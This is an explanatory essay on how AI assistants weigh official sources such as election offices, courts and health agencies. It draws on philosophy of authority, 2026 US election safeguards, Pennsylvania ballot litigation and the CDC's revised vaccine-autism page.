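# How AI assistants should choose which official sources to defer to in different countries

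## What it means for an assistant to defer to an official source

People ask AI assistants when voter registration closes, whether vaccines cause autism, and who won a disputed election. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often answer with the help of an official source, such as an election office, a health agency, or a court. Sometimes the assistant repeats what the source has published, and sometimes it only gives a link. Which source it should rely on, and how far, depends a good deal on the question, because an office can decide when registration closes but not what causes autism.

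Deference here means giving a body's statement weight because of who issued it, beyond the evidence it offers. Referral means naming or linking to a body where the user can get or check an answer. An assistant can do either without the other. If it gives a registration date because the state's election site lists that date, it has deferred to the site, even if it doesn't link to it. If it writes its own answer about vaccines and adds a link to a health agency, it has referred the user to the agency but may have given the agency's opinion no weight.

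Some writers use "deference" to mean something stronger. The legal scholar Paul Horwitz, in *Three Facts of Deference*, defines it as "the substitution by a decisionmaker of someone else's judgment for its own". Philosophers disagree about whether deference should go that far. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, uses "preemptionism" for the view that an authority's belief should replace all of a layperson's own reasons on the topic, and reports that some critics think this concedes too much to the authority. The term "weight" covers both views, with full substitution as the extreme case.

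### Rule questions, evidence questions and mixed questions

The registration deadline is a rule question, meaning its right answer is whatever the competent authority, the body with the legal power to decide, has validly laid down. The date a legislature or election office picks is the deadline because they picked it. The philosopher John Searle (1975), in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, called such utterances declarations, where "saying makes it so". "You're fired" and a declaration of war are examples. They work only inside an institution, and only for a speaker who holds the right position in it. Piñeros Glasscock (2020), in *Authoritative Knowledge*, describes how such a speaker knows what they have declared. A nurse asks a new father what his baby is called. He hasn't thought about it, so he considers for a moment and says "Juliana". He now knows the baby's name without having looked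 anything up, because his answer made it her name.

An election office is in roughly that position with its own deadline, except that the web page giving the deadline is rarely the act that set it. Legislators passed a statute, and someone later typed the date into a website. A typing error on the site does not ordinarily change the date in the statute, which is why the definition includes the words "validly laid down". Even the plainest question about a rule therefore includes a small question of fact about whether the office has reported its own rule correctly. It usually has, and there is usually nobody better placed to know.

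Whether vaccines cause autism is an evidence question, which the facts settle regardless of what any office says. Statements that answer it belong to the class Searle called representatives, in which the speaker tries to fit words to the world. The simplest test for whether a statement belongs to this class is whether it can be called true or false. If a health minister announced that vaccines cause autism, the announcement would not make it true. The statement of the minister's agency can only be evidence, though the agency may still be an excellent guide because it employs people who have read the studies.

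An assistant needs to classify the specific question, more than the topic or the office, as one of rule or fact. The same ministry may explain on one page whether a child must have a given vaccine before starting school, which is a rule question, and whether vaccines cause autism, which is a factual one. The answer to a rule question can depend on where the user lives. Voter registration deadlines differ between US states, and North Dakota has no voter registration, so a correct answer for one user can be wrong for another. A vaccine's effect does not change between states, although what officials say about it may.

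The disputed election is a mixed question because officials who certify a result both report on the ballots and create a legal fact. The certified result can differ from the actual count. Searle called such acts representative declarations and gave the examples of a judge and a baseball umpire. If the umpire calls a runner out and the call survives appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, even if nobody tagged him. The umpire can also lie when making the call, whereas Searle observed that a head of state cannot lie in the act of declaring war.

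In the chapter "Formalism and Rule-Scepticism" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagines players who have kept their own score and then appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are now final, whatever the players think the score is. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If a drunk or dishonest scorer records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts even though the ruling is wrong. Hart contrasts this with a different game, "scorer's discretion", in which no ruling could be wrong because the score is whatever the scorer chooses.

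*Final But Not Infallible* (1998), a conference paper on judicial decisions, takes up a puzzle from the legal theorist Dick Ruiter. If a judge who declares a man guilty thereby makes him guilty, then a wrongful conviction is a true statement, which is absurd. The paper avoids this by separating two things the judge does. The verdict settles the dispute between the parties and creates a legal fact, which stands until somebody has it overturned. The judge also claims that the verdict is right, and that claim succeeds only if the man really is guilty under the law.

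"Who won the election?" can mean "Whom did the officials certify?" or "Who received more valid votes?" The answer to both is nearly always the same, but after a fraudulent count, officials may certify a candidate who received fewer valid votes than an opponent. When a party alleges fraud, an assistant that gives only the certified name may therefore appear to be confirming that this candidate received more valid votes.

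### Competent authority and epistemic authority

A competent authority is the body with the legal power to decide a given matter in a given place. An epistemic authority is a body whose statements are good evidence of what is true, whatever its legal powers. The distinction is old and has several names. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) separates practical authorities, whose directives are reasons to act, from theoretical ones, such as a doctor making a diagnosis, whose judgments are reasons to believe. Rosen's *Two Logics of Authority* (2014) distinguishes "decisionist" from "epistemic" authority. Horwitz finds that courts defer on both grounds in constitutional law, and that the two are separate but overlap.

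The reasons for deferring to an official body differ in what they require of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most theorists agree that the directives of a legitimate authority are content-independent reasons: a driver should keep to 55 miles an hour because the right body set that limit, and would have had the same reason to keep to 50 if the body had chosen that instead. A registration deadline works the same way, but an agency's statement about autism is worth deferring to only if the agency would have said something else had the studies come out differently.

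A body can be a competent authority without being an epistemic one. If an election commission certifies a count it knows to be false, its certificate still puts somebody in office, but its announcement is almost worthless as evidence of how people voted. The reverse also happens. The Associated Press, a news agency, has no legal part in deciding American elections, yet OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that AP's live vote counts would appear in ChatGPT for the United States and Brazil. The same notice adds, "Election officials remain the authority on voting rules and certified results."

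Many public bodies hold both kinds of authority, often because legislators gave them power on account of their knowledge. Jäger's example is the head of a fire department, who commands because she knows about fires. A drug regulator is similar. But legal power isn't proof of knowledge, since an agency can keep its powers after its experts leave. Epistemic authority is limited to a subject and may not last. Jäger borrows a case from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski in which a doctor whose advice was always sound tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient, Jäger writes, should then stop treating her as a medical authority. Being an authority is also different from being thought one, so an agency can keep the public's trust after it has stopped deserving it, or lose that trust while its work is still good.

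Jäger's definitions also make a body an epistemic authority only *for* a particular person, and only if it is substantially better placed to know than that person is. A source that is right 80% of the time is not much of an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. A national health agency easily meets this condition for most users. It is less obvious that it does for a model trained on much of the same literature, and disagreements about how far assistants should defer are often disagreements about whether the agency is substantially better placed than the model.

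### Contested, captured and varying authorities

A contested authority is a body whose claim to decide a matter is disputed by a rival body, a court or other states. In Cyprus, the internationally recognised republic claims the whole island, while a separate administration that only Turkey recognises as a state governs the north and holds its own elections. The question "When does registration close?" therefore has two answers there, and an assistant that chooses one takes some position on who may set the date. Hart distinguished doubts about whether a subordinate body has exceeded its powers, which a court can settle by reading the parent statute, from doubts about the ultimate tests of what counts as law. Rival governments raise the second kind of doubt, and each may have its own courts.

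A captured authority keeps its legal office, but its statements serve a political or private interest instead of its stated task. Critics said this of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) after it rewrote its page on vaccines and autism in November 2025. The label is often disputed, since officials accused of capture tend to reply that they are correcting their predecessors' bias. Hart's example of the scorer in a game is a useful model. A game survives a few bad rulings, but if they become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, the players are at some point playing "scorer's discretion" under the old name. Hart gave no figure for that point, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Horwitz says a body should demand deference only for decisions it reached "in the full and fair exercise" of its authority.

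Whether an assistant should still defer to a captured official source depends on the kind of question. A captured election commission's registration deadline still binds voters unless a court strikes it down, and a user who ignores it may lose the chance to vote. On an evidence question, capture removes the reason for deferring. A disputed election result involves both kinds of question, so the assistant can still defer to the commission on the legal part of the answer but not on the factual part.

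Choosing a source can be difficult even when nobody disputes which bodies are official, because the right body varies by country. For the 2024 elections, Anthropic directed American users to TurboVote, a voter information service, and users elsewhere to sources such as the UK Electoral Commission and the European Parliament's elections site. OpenAI likewise sent people with certain questions about voting in the European election to the Parliament's site. The assistant has to work out where the user is, and users often do not say.

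### Where deference enters an assistant

A developer can raise or lower an assistant's deference in several places, and a change in one does not necessarily carry over to the others.

A model first learns about official bodies and their rules from its training data, a large body of text that extends to a cutoff date. In post-training, the developer rewards some responses over others, which affects how readily the model sides with an official body or departs from it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's published account of how its models should think and behave, asks Claude to match its confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even where that puts it in tension with official scientific or government bodies.

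Models come out of these stages with habits of deference already in place. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models conflicting information attributed to different kinds of source. Taken together, the models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts. All of them preferred a claim with a named source to a claim with none. The ranking was also strictly transitive, meaning that it contained no cycles. Because the tests used finished models, they cannot show how much of the habit came from the training text and how much from post-training. A preference for government sources as a type also doesn't help a model decide what to do when two governments claim the same office, or when a government has captured its statistics bureau.

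The system prompt consists of instructions that the developer, or a business using the model, places before each conversation. These instructions can set how the model treats a subject without retraining it. Anthropic includes instructions on political neutrality in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In 2024 it also used the system prompt to remind Claude of its cutoff date.

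Web retrieval lets the model search for and read current pages while it answers, so the search results determine which offices it sees. In April 2026, Anthropic tested two of its models on more than 600 prompts about the US midterms, and they searched 92% and 95% of the time. These rates don't measure which pages the models then relied on, which is harder to test.

Fixed banners and partner data show users material that people have chosen, regardless of which sources the model would have selected. Claude shows a banner pointing to TurboVote when someone asks about registration or polling places in the US midterms. OpenAI brings data from Democracy Works, the organisation that runs TurboVote, directly into ChatGPT. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that Anthropic's banners appear in addition to the generated answer, so a correct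 link can appear beside a wrong date. Democracy Works compiles its information with state and local election officials but is not itself a competent authority, so users who rely on it are trusting both the officials and Democracy Works' copying of their information.

### Five views

None of this machinery settles whom an assistant ought to defer to, and there are five main answers.

- The assistant should rely on the office that the law makes responsible and send the user there, which fits the way States United's *AI and Elections*, a study of ChatGPT and Google's AI, treats state election websites.
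- It should follow the consensus of scientists and professionals in the relevant field, whether or not the responsible office agrees with them.
- It should accept what the government in actual control of a territory calls official there.
- It should defer only to bodies that have earned it, by being independent of those with a stake in the answer and open about how they reach their conclusions.
- It should weigh the evidence itself, treating official statements as part of that evidence, and tell the user where the authorities disagree.

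## The view that the legally responsible office should decide

According to the first of the five views, an assistant should find the office that the law makes responsible, rely on what it has published, and send the user there. For example, a voter in Pennsylvania who wants to know when registration closes could ask a chatbot, look at Wikipedia, or go to the Pennsylvania Department of State's website. Of the three, only the department has a legal role in running the election, and people who hold this view consider that sufficient reason to rely on it.

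States United make the practical argument for deferring to election offices. Secretaries of state and local clerks keep the registration databases, administer mail voting and certify results, so the office that publishes a deadline also applies it, and changes appear there first. They argue that no other kind of source has the same legal responsibility for being right about a voter's own jurisdiction, though they concede that state sites vary in quality.

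Another argument for the view is that a voter who relied on an office's page with the wrong date is in a stronger position than one who relied on a chatbot's better-informed guess. The clerks who process the forms may well be using the same wrong date, and the voter has an official to complain to and perhaps a case in court. The view is also easy to check, because anyone can look up which office a statute names, whereas people can argue forever about which office is honest. Finally, it stops a company with hundreds of millions of users from deciding for itself whose account of the voting rules they hear.

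Election officials make the same case for themselves. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) runs a campaign called #TrustedInfo2026 that promotes election officials as "the trusted sources of election information" and directs voters to their websites. NASS started it in November 2019 and has renewed it for every federal election since. Officials' requests for trust are not evidence that they deserve it, but the campaign's directory shows that the responsible office differs from state to state. Forty secretaries of state are their state's chief election official. The directory links to the lieutenant governor for Alaska, a state board for New York, and a commission for Wisconsin.

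### Raz's service conception

The best-known philosophical defence of deferring to an office is in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. He called it the service conception because, on his account, authorities exist to serve the people they direct.

Raz starts with two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator. The arbitrator should base the decision on the reasons that already applied to them, such as who promised what to whom. Raz calls this the dependence thesis. Once the arbitrator has ruled, the ruling replaces those reasons, which Raz calls the pre-emption thesis. There would be no point in having an arbitrator if the loser could weigh the ruling against the original reasons and follow whichever was stronger.

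Raz uses the normal justification thesis to explain why anybody would accept such an arrangement. Under this thesis, the normal way to show that a body has authority over a person is to show that the person is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" if he accepts its directives as binding and tries to follow them than if he tries to follow the reasons directly.

A registration deadline passes this test easily. A voter has a reason to submit her form on time, and clerks need the rolls closed early enough to prepare for polling day. But she can't work out by reasoning alone whether the deadline should be 15 or 30 days before the election, so somebody has to pick a number. Raz counted this kind of coordination among the main things authorities are good for.

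Whether vaccines cause autism is a harder case. Raz meant his thesis to cover authorities on what to believe as well as on what to do, so defenders of the legal-office view can't use it to justify deference on rules but not on facts. A health agency can therefore meet Raz's test on a question of fact if the user is likely to end up with truer beliefs by accepting its conclusions. It can also fail the test, as in Raz's example of an expert pharmacologist, who may not be subject to the government's authority on the safety of drugs even though other citizens are.

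Either way, the argument about vaccines doesn't rely on the agency's legal power. To extend the legal-office view to vaccines, a defender has to examine the agency's record, which means adopting one of the rival views. The legal-office view is defensible only for questions about rules and the legal part of mixed questions. That is enough to support States United's argument, which is about deadlines, polling places and ballots.

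Raz's thesis applies person by person, as Jäger's definition does, and an assistant often can't tell whether a teenager or a pharmacologist is typing. Raz also distinguished great mistakes from clear ones. The answer to a long sum can be off by thousands without anyone noticing until they add it up again, while a trivial error may be obvious at a glance, such as a whole-number total when exactly one of the figures has a decimal fraction. Raz left open whether a clearly mistaken directive still binds, but checking for clear mistakes doesn't require redoing the authority's work. An assistant that finds a registration deadline dated after the election can flag it and still defer on everything else.

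The legal philosopher Scott Hershovitz objected in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (2003) that Raz's test leaves out how an authority got its power. A think tank might choose better registration deadlines than a legislature, but it still has no right to set them. This objection is a bigger problem for Raz than for the legal-office view, which always rested partly on who has the right to decide.

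### What developers built for the 2026 elections

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all brought in an intermediary, Democracy Works, the non-profit behind TurboVote. If they had followed this view strictly, their assistants would send American voters only to their state's election site.

Claude's TurboVote banner only refers voters elsewhere, and Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil. ChatGPT also defers, by putting Democracy Works data into its answers. OpenAI announced on 20 October 2026 that the integration was live in the US across languages, with links to official election sources for checking details. Google's plan mixes direct and indirect sources. *How we're supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes tools in Search and the Gemini app that show polling locations and deadlines from state and local governments and from Democracy Works, with live results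 from the Associated Press.

Developers use non-profits even though the states publish the same information free. They call these partners reliable or nonpartisan and explain little more, but there are some plausible reasons. Fifty states and thousands of local jurisdictions publish their rules in different formats, and a developer would rather maintain one connection than thousands. Democracy Works also does the necessary work of monitoring changes through the election period. Although States United insists on state websites, it also recommends banners like TurboVote's, because a banner stays correct when the generated text is wrong.

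AI companies probably have a political reason as well. Tech Policy Press reports that the right has attacked them for alleged bias, and that Donald Trump threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail after Zuckerberg helped fund election infrastructure in 2020. A company in that position may prefer a nonpartisan intermediary to a site run by an elected secretary of state who belongs to a party.

Along with the work, the developer hands Democracy Works decisions about which office counts as the source for a given rule, how fast to update after a change, and what to tell voters when a court and an agency disagree. These decisions are clerical for a registration deadline, but for a rule under litigation they require interpreting court orders, which the law gives Democracy Works no special standing to do. The AP's role is easier to defend in the US, because no office has certified results on election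 night and voters want to know the count. The case is weaker in Brazil, where a single national electoral court runs the election and publishes the count itself.

### Federal agencies against state officials

American states run elections, but federal agencies enforce federal voting law and hold citizenship records. In 2026 the two levels of government publicly disagreed, and an assistant looking for "the official source" could find one at either level.

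In July the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) opened a joint website on election integrity. Its index page, the Department of Justice's *Nationwide Enforcement Actions*, links to an entry for each state. Democracy Docket's *Trump’s DOJ launched a new ‘election integrity’ website. It’s riddled with errors* (2026) reports mistakes in these entries. Democracy Docket is an advocacy outlet whose founder, Marc Elias, chairs a law firm that represents Democratic Party committees, so its evaluative language needs discounting, but many of the errors it found are easy to check. The site listed inspections of election records in three states as completed on 14 August, about a month before that date. It also announced monitors for "New Bedford County" in Massachusetts, which doesn't exist. These are clear mistakes in Raz's sense, and an assistant could catch them without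 any opinion on voter fraud.

The omissions are harder to catch. By Democracy Docket's count, the department had lost all 16 of its lawsuits for state voter rolls that had reached a district court ruling, but the department's pages for those states omitted the losses. On its New York page, the Department of Justice (2026) used the heading "DOJ Sued New York for Failing to Provide Federal Election Records". The department did sue, but the lawsuit is about whether New York failed in a duty.

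In a related dispute, DHS claimed to have found noncitizens on the voter rolls of California, Nevada, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and asked the states to respond. It did not explain its method, according to Michigan Public (2026), and top election officials in at least three of the four states wrote back to question the figures. OPB's *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (2026) reported in August that the department had since conceded overstating them. A federal official had offered Nevada only voter ID numbers from the state's own public list, and Nevada replied that it could not do an analysis "without real verifiable information".

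By then the conflict had gone beyond web pages. Deese (2026) reported in *DOJ's Dhillon says states have 'homework to do' ahead of midterms* that the Justice Department had warned state election officials of possible criminal liability. In NPR's *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (2026), local officials from both parties said they were avoiding sharing voter data with the federal government. One of them, Matt Crane, a former Republican county clerk who runs Colorado's association of local election officials, was advising counties not to work with DHS at all.

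The legal-office view handles much of this. New York is responsible for its registration deadline, even if a website carries federal seals, so an assistant would still defer to New York on that question. It would defer to the Justice Department on which lawsuits the department has filed, and to the courts on how those lawsuits ended. An assistant that follows this view would have little trouble with the July website.

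The number of noncitizens on Nevada's voter rolls, by contrast, is a question of evidence. DHS holds citizenship records and Nevada holds the rolls, so each office is responsible for half of the information needed to answer it, and no statute can make either office's figure correct. An assistant that chose DHS in July as the competent federal agency would have repeated a number that DHS abandoned in August.

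### The undated ballots in Pennsylvania

The view ought to be strongest when a dispute is about a rule, as it is with Pennsylvania's mail ballots. A 2019 state law requires mail voters to sign and date a declaration on the return envelope. The dispute is over what should happen to a ballot whose envelope has no date or the wrong date.

In April 2023 the Pennsylvania Department of State (2023) told counties to set such ballots aside and not count them. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Voting by Mail Ballot* (2024), a poster for voters, carried the same rule, that a ballot would count "only if" the voter had signed and dated the outer envelope. A federal district court found the requirement unconstitutional in March 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed in August. Votebeat (2025) reported that the judges considered the burden on voters minimal but found that the state's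 reasons for throwing the ballots out did not justify even that. When the full court declined to rehear the case, Phipps (2025) dissented in *Eakin v. Adams County Board of Elections*, joined by five colleagues.

The poster is out of date, so an assistant that found it in a search and deferred to it would mislead voters. The state's current page could also mislead them, though less obviously. For the November 2026 election, the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania told voters to write the current date on the declaration and warned that a ballot would not count if they did not "complete the declaration", without mentioning the ruling. The instruction is sound, but a voter who has already posted an undated envelope would reasonably conclude that her vote was lost. Before the May primary, Walker (2026) reported in *Mail ballot dating rules in flux for years* that counties could not reject a ballot for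 a missing or wrong date, that appeals were pending, and that election officials still recommended writing the date.

It is also unclear who speaks for Pennsylvania. Metro Philadelphia's *Pennsylvania must count mail ballots with date errors, court rules* reports that Governor Josh Shapiro celebrated the appeals ruling and said "my team" had argued for it. The state's elected attorney general, David Sunday, then asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the ruling, in the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026). *Supreme Court asks Trump administration views on Pennsylvania mail-in ballot dispute* (Chung, 2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the justices asked the administration whether they should take the case. The Third Circuit's ruling still stood at that point.

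Defenders of the legal-office view can reasonably reply that the law ranks its own sources. A statute outranks an agency's guidance, and a court order that finds the statute unconstitutional outranks both. The opinions of the governor and the attorney general don't change what counties must do while the order is in force. On this reply, the assistant that repeated the poster applied the view badly, because it should have deferred to the legal system that gives the poster its force.

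Even when the ranking works, an assistant has to apply it with some care. On the same day in June, the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that states may count mail ballots that arrive after Election Day if voters posted them in time, according to 6abc's *Supreme Court allows counting of late-arriving mail-in ballots* (2026). The decision ended a dispute over laws in more than half the states, but Pennsylvania is not one of them. Its counties must have the ballot by 8 p.m. on Election Day, whatever the postmark. If an assistant told a voter in Pittsburgh that the Supreme Court allows late ballots, it would be citing the highest court in the country, and she could still lose her vote. The ruling limits what deadlines states may choose, but her deadline is set by state law, which ranks lower.

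### Where the ranking runs out

A ranking of sources tells an assistant which of two conflicting documents to follow, but it helps less when nobody is sure whether they conflict. In October 2024 a Pennsylvania state court held that Philadelphia had to count 69 undated or misdated ballots from a September special election. Spotlight PA (2024) reported that the decision did not explicitly apply to the general election the following week, which left county officials with another ruling to interpret. Officials in three counties later cited that court's decisions when they sought to count such ballots. The state Supreme Court ruled four to three that they could not, saying that the lower court's rulings did not cover the general election (Spotlight PA, 2024). County officials and their lawyers had read the orders and reached a conclusion that the majority rejected, so it is hard to see how an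 assistant, or Democracy Works, could have been confident about what the orders required.

Two courts can also consider the same rule at the same time. While the federal case over undated ballots was before the US Supreme Court, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court was considering a separate case under the state constitution, according to Democracy Docket's *Supreme Court signals it will hear high-stakes case on Pennsylvania mail ballots*. The US Supreme Court has the final say on federal law. If it upheld the date requirement, the Pennsylvania court could still strike the requirement down, because it has the final say on state law, and the undated ballots would count.

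The legal position can also change quickly. In late August 2026 the US Supreme Court sided with the Trump administration over an executive order restricting mail voting, which Democratic officials in 23 states had sued to block (Whitehurst and Riccardi, *Supreme Court Sides With Trump Administration on Mail Voting Restrictions*, 2026). Shapiro responded that "nothing has changed here in Pennsylvania for November's election" (The Keystone, *No changes yet to Pa.’s mail-in voting process following Supreme Court order*, 2026). On 10 September an appeals court upheld a block on the order (Miller, *Trump's order to limit mail voting blocked by appeals court*, 2026). Four days later, with voting already under way, the Supreme Court rejected the restrictions "for now" (6abc, *SCOTUS rejects Trump mail ballot restrictions for now ahead of midterms*, 2026).

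An assistant that ranked the Supreme Court above a governor, as the law does, could easily have told Pennsylvanians in August that new restrictions applied to them. The governor's statement was the better guide to what a voter had to do that week. Without disputing the Court's authority, he described what its preliminary order had changed in his state, which was not clear from a headline about the order.

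All of these disputes took place inside one legal system, and the participants agreed on which courts could settle them. Rival governments that each have their own courts share no ranking of those courts.

Within a single system, an assistant can sometimes avoid choosing between official sources. A Pennsylvania voter who writes the correct date on her ballot envelope won't have her ballot rejected over the date, however the courts rule, so an assistant can advise her to do so without predicting the ruling. If she has already mailed an undated envelope, the assistant can only explain which order is in force and as of what date, warn that an appeal could change it, and refer her to the county board that has her ballot.

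## The view that scientific and professional consensus should decide

On questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, supporters of the second view want an assistant to follow the body of research and the professional societies that review it, whatever the responsible office has announced. No court can settle these questions, whereas a final court order could end the disputes over Pennsylvania's ballots because they were about rules.

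Supporters' best argument is that people deferred to health agencies because the agencies offered a convenient summary of scientific research. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania points out that for decades the CDC and groups such as the American Medical Association (AMA) agreed with each other because both relied on the same scientific knowledge. Someone who trusted the CDC about vaccines in 2015 was in effect trusting that research. If the agency changes its summary when the research hasn't changed, people lose that reason to trust the summary, but they can still rely on the research.

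A scientific consensus is also much harder to change than a government web page. A health secretary can order staff to rewrite a page overnight, but overturning a research finding takes new results that hold up when other groups check them, often in other countries and with separate funding. A finding that passes these checks applies everywhere, so an assistant can use it without knowing where the user lives.

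Scientific and professional societies are useful because few users could make sense of thousands of papers of uneven quality. A society's committee reads the papers, discards the weak ones and endorses a conclusion. That conclusion deserves weight only as a report on the research.

### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Until late 2025, the CDC said on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism. On 19 November, according to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, the agency changed the page to say that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" was not evidence-based. *CDC quietly changes vaccine and autism stance after years of controversy* (Rudy, 2025) quotes the agency's reason, that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" of a causal link. The agency added that health authorities had ignored studies supporting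 one. Good Morning America reported that the page also announced a "comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism" by Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees the CDC.

The old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", stayed in place with an asterisk. According to a footnote, it stayed because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee, Bill Cassidy, a physician whose vote Kennedy had needed to become health secretary. An assistant that searched the page could therefore quote the CDC accurately using either the heading or the text beneath it.

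The agency's reason is right in one sense. No study can rule out every effect, since a small enough one couldn't be told apart from chance differences between children. But a study can limit how large the effect could be. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine received autism diagnoses at 0.93 times the rate of those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The best estimate is therefore no increase, and the top of the range is a 2% increase. Since about 1% of the children had a diagnosis, a 2% increase would mean roughly one more diagnosis for every 5,000 vaccinated children.

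The evidence on some other infant vaccines is thinner. The CDC cited a 2012 Institute of Medicine review that found too little evidence to decide whether vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough cause autism. Those vaccines contain aluminium. Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Aluminum-Adsorbed Vaccines and Chronic Diseases in Childhood*, have since studied 1.2 million Danish children and found no more autism among those whose vaccines contained more of it. An assistant that follows the research would be more exact than either version of the CDC's sentence. It would tell a parent that large studies have found no link, that the case is strongest for MMR, and that nobody has good evidence that any vaccine causes autism.

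The societies responded within a day. On 20 November, the American Academy of Family Physicians released the *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), whose signatories wrote that researchers worldwide had studied the claim for more than 25 years and had all reached the same conclusion. The signatories included groups that represent autistic people and their families, who have little to gain from vaccine sales. The Infectious Diseases Society of America called the changes "reckless and harmful" and blamed politics. Some autism scientists went further, and The Transmitter quotes a reference to "the junta that took over" the agency. An assistant can report what the studies found without sharing that opinion of the CDC's leaders.

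### How the public reacted

The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,006 US adults from 21 to 24 November, days after the change. It asked whose recommendation they would be more likely to accept if the AMA and the CDC disagreed on the safety of a vaccine (*Omnibus SSRS*, 2025). Of the respondents, 35% chose the AMA, 16% chose the CDC, 21% chose neither and 27% weren't sure. The margin of error was 3.4 percentage points.

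More people in both parties would accept the AMA's recommendation over the CDC's than the reverse, by 43% to 18% among Democrats and 31% to 13% among Republicans. Annenberg's director of survey research said that "most" people in every political group would choose the AMA, but its share did not reach half in any group. Slightly more Republicans chose neither body (32%) than chose the AMA. Adults under 30 leaned towards the CDC, by 24% to 19%, but the gap was not statistically significant.

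Later polling found similar results. Scientific American's *Americans’ trust in federal vaccine recommendations declines markedly under Trump* reports an Ipsos and Axios poll in which about one in three people said they had more confidence in the vaccine guidelines of the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main US society of children's doctors, than in the CDC's, while only 8% preferred the CDC's.

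These polls don't show which body is right, since the Danish children's diagnoses don't depend on public opinion. They are more useful for deciding how an assistant should word its answer. Almost half of Annenberg's respondents picked neither body or weren't sure, so just naming the AMA would not persuade many of them. Half also didn't know which statement about autism was on the CDC's site, and another 19% picked the old one. A user who asks for the CDC's position may not know that it has changed, so the assistant should mention the change.

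A team led by Robert Böhm, a social psychologist at the University of Vienna, tested the wording in an experiment that *Science* published in spring 2026. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre in Minnesota, describes the design in *Words matter*. The researchers divided 2,989 US adults into three groups. One read the CDC's earlier text, one read the revised text, and a control group read neither. All participants then rated statements about vaccines, science and government on a seven-point scale.

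People who read the revised text judged vaccines riskier and were less inclined to get the recommended ones. They also trusted the CDC less and leaned more towards conspiratorial reasoning. The effects were similar whatever their politics. CIDRAP reports the direction of these effects but not their size. Questionnaire answers also imperfectly predict whether parents will later have their children vaccinated.

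An assistant that repeats the revised text puts its users in the position of Böhm's second group, possibly many thousands of times a day. That would be a serious harm if the text is misleading, but the experiment can't establish that it is. A true warning also makes people think a product is riskier, and if vaccines did cause autism, the second group would have been right to hesitate. Evidence that the text is misleading has to come from research on children.

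### The cut in the childhood schedule

In January 2026 the dispute moved from a web page to the childhood schedule, the federal list of vaccines recommended at each age. President Trump had asked for a comparison with other rich countries in December. On 5 January, HHS adopted a schedule that sorted vaccines into three groups, as KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) explains. Some remained routine for every child, some were now only for children at high risk, and the rest came under "shared clinical decision-making", which means families decide with their doctors, without a general recommendation. Routine vaccines now covered 11 diseases, down from 17. When Trump repeated the scheme in an August order, the vaccines left to families and doctors included those against hepatitis B, rotavirus and influenza, according to AJMC (2026).

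The AAP broke with the CDC and kept its own schedule, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. By August, KFF counted 30 states (counting the District of Columbia) that had moved to separate their policy from federal recommendations for at least one childhood vaccine. Some rely on the AAP's schedule, while others use their own recommendations or the older federal ones.

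The AAP and other groups sued, arguing that HHS had broken the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. They won their first victory in March, according to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026). The judge blocked the January schedule and Kennedy's appointments to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, the panel of outside experts that advises the CDC. The ruling restored the schedule that was in place before June 2025, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists (2026).

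Trump signed orders in May and August that backed the shorter schedule, but neither changed the schedule in force. The Association of Health Care Journalists says only the CDC director can change it, and only after an open meeting of the committee. KFF said the August order might offer a way around these requirements because it asks a task force of federal officials to reassess the timing of childhood vaccines and adjust the schedule. The task force had 90 days to produce a plan, according to Groom Law Group.

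The block was still in place on 6 October, when a federal appeals court in Boston heard the government's challenge. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reported that a Justice Department lawyer complained that the committee couldn't meet because the courts might block any new members too. The judges had doubts about the order, and one couldn't tell what authority it was based on, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers*. But a government victory would not by itself bring back the January schedule. As the Arizona Public Health Association (2026) reads it, Kennedy would regain the committee and would then have to use it to make the changes. In September, a judge in California let a coalition of states proceed with a separate challenge, according to Law360's *State Coalition Can Pursue Challenge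 To HHS Vax Overhaul*.

As a result, the federal schedule in force is the one the AAP sued to restore. The CDC's autism page, which the ruling didn't affect, still contradicts the AAP. An assistant that had decided in November 2025 to trust or distrust the whole CDC would now be wrong about either the schedule or the autism page.

### Where national guidelines can reasonably differ

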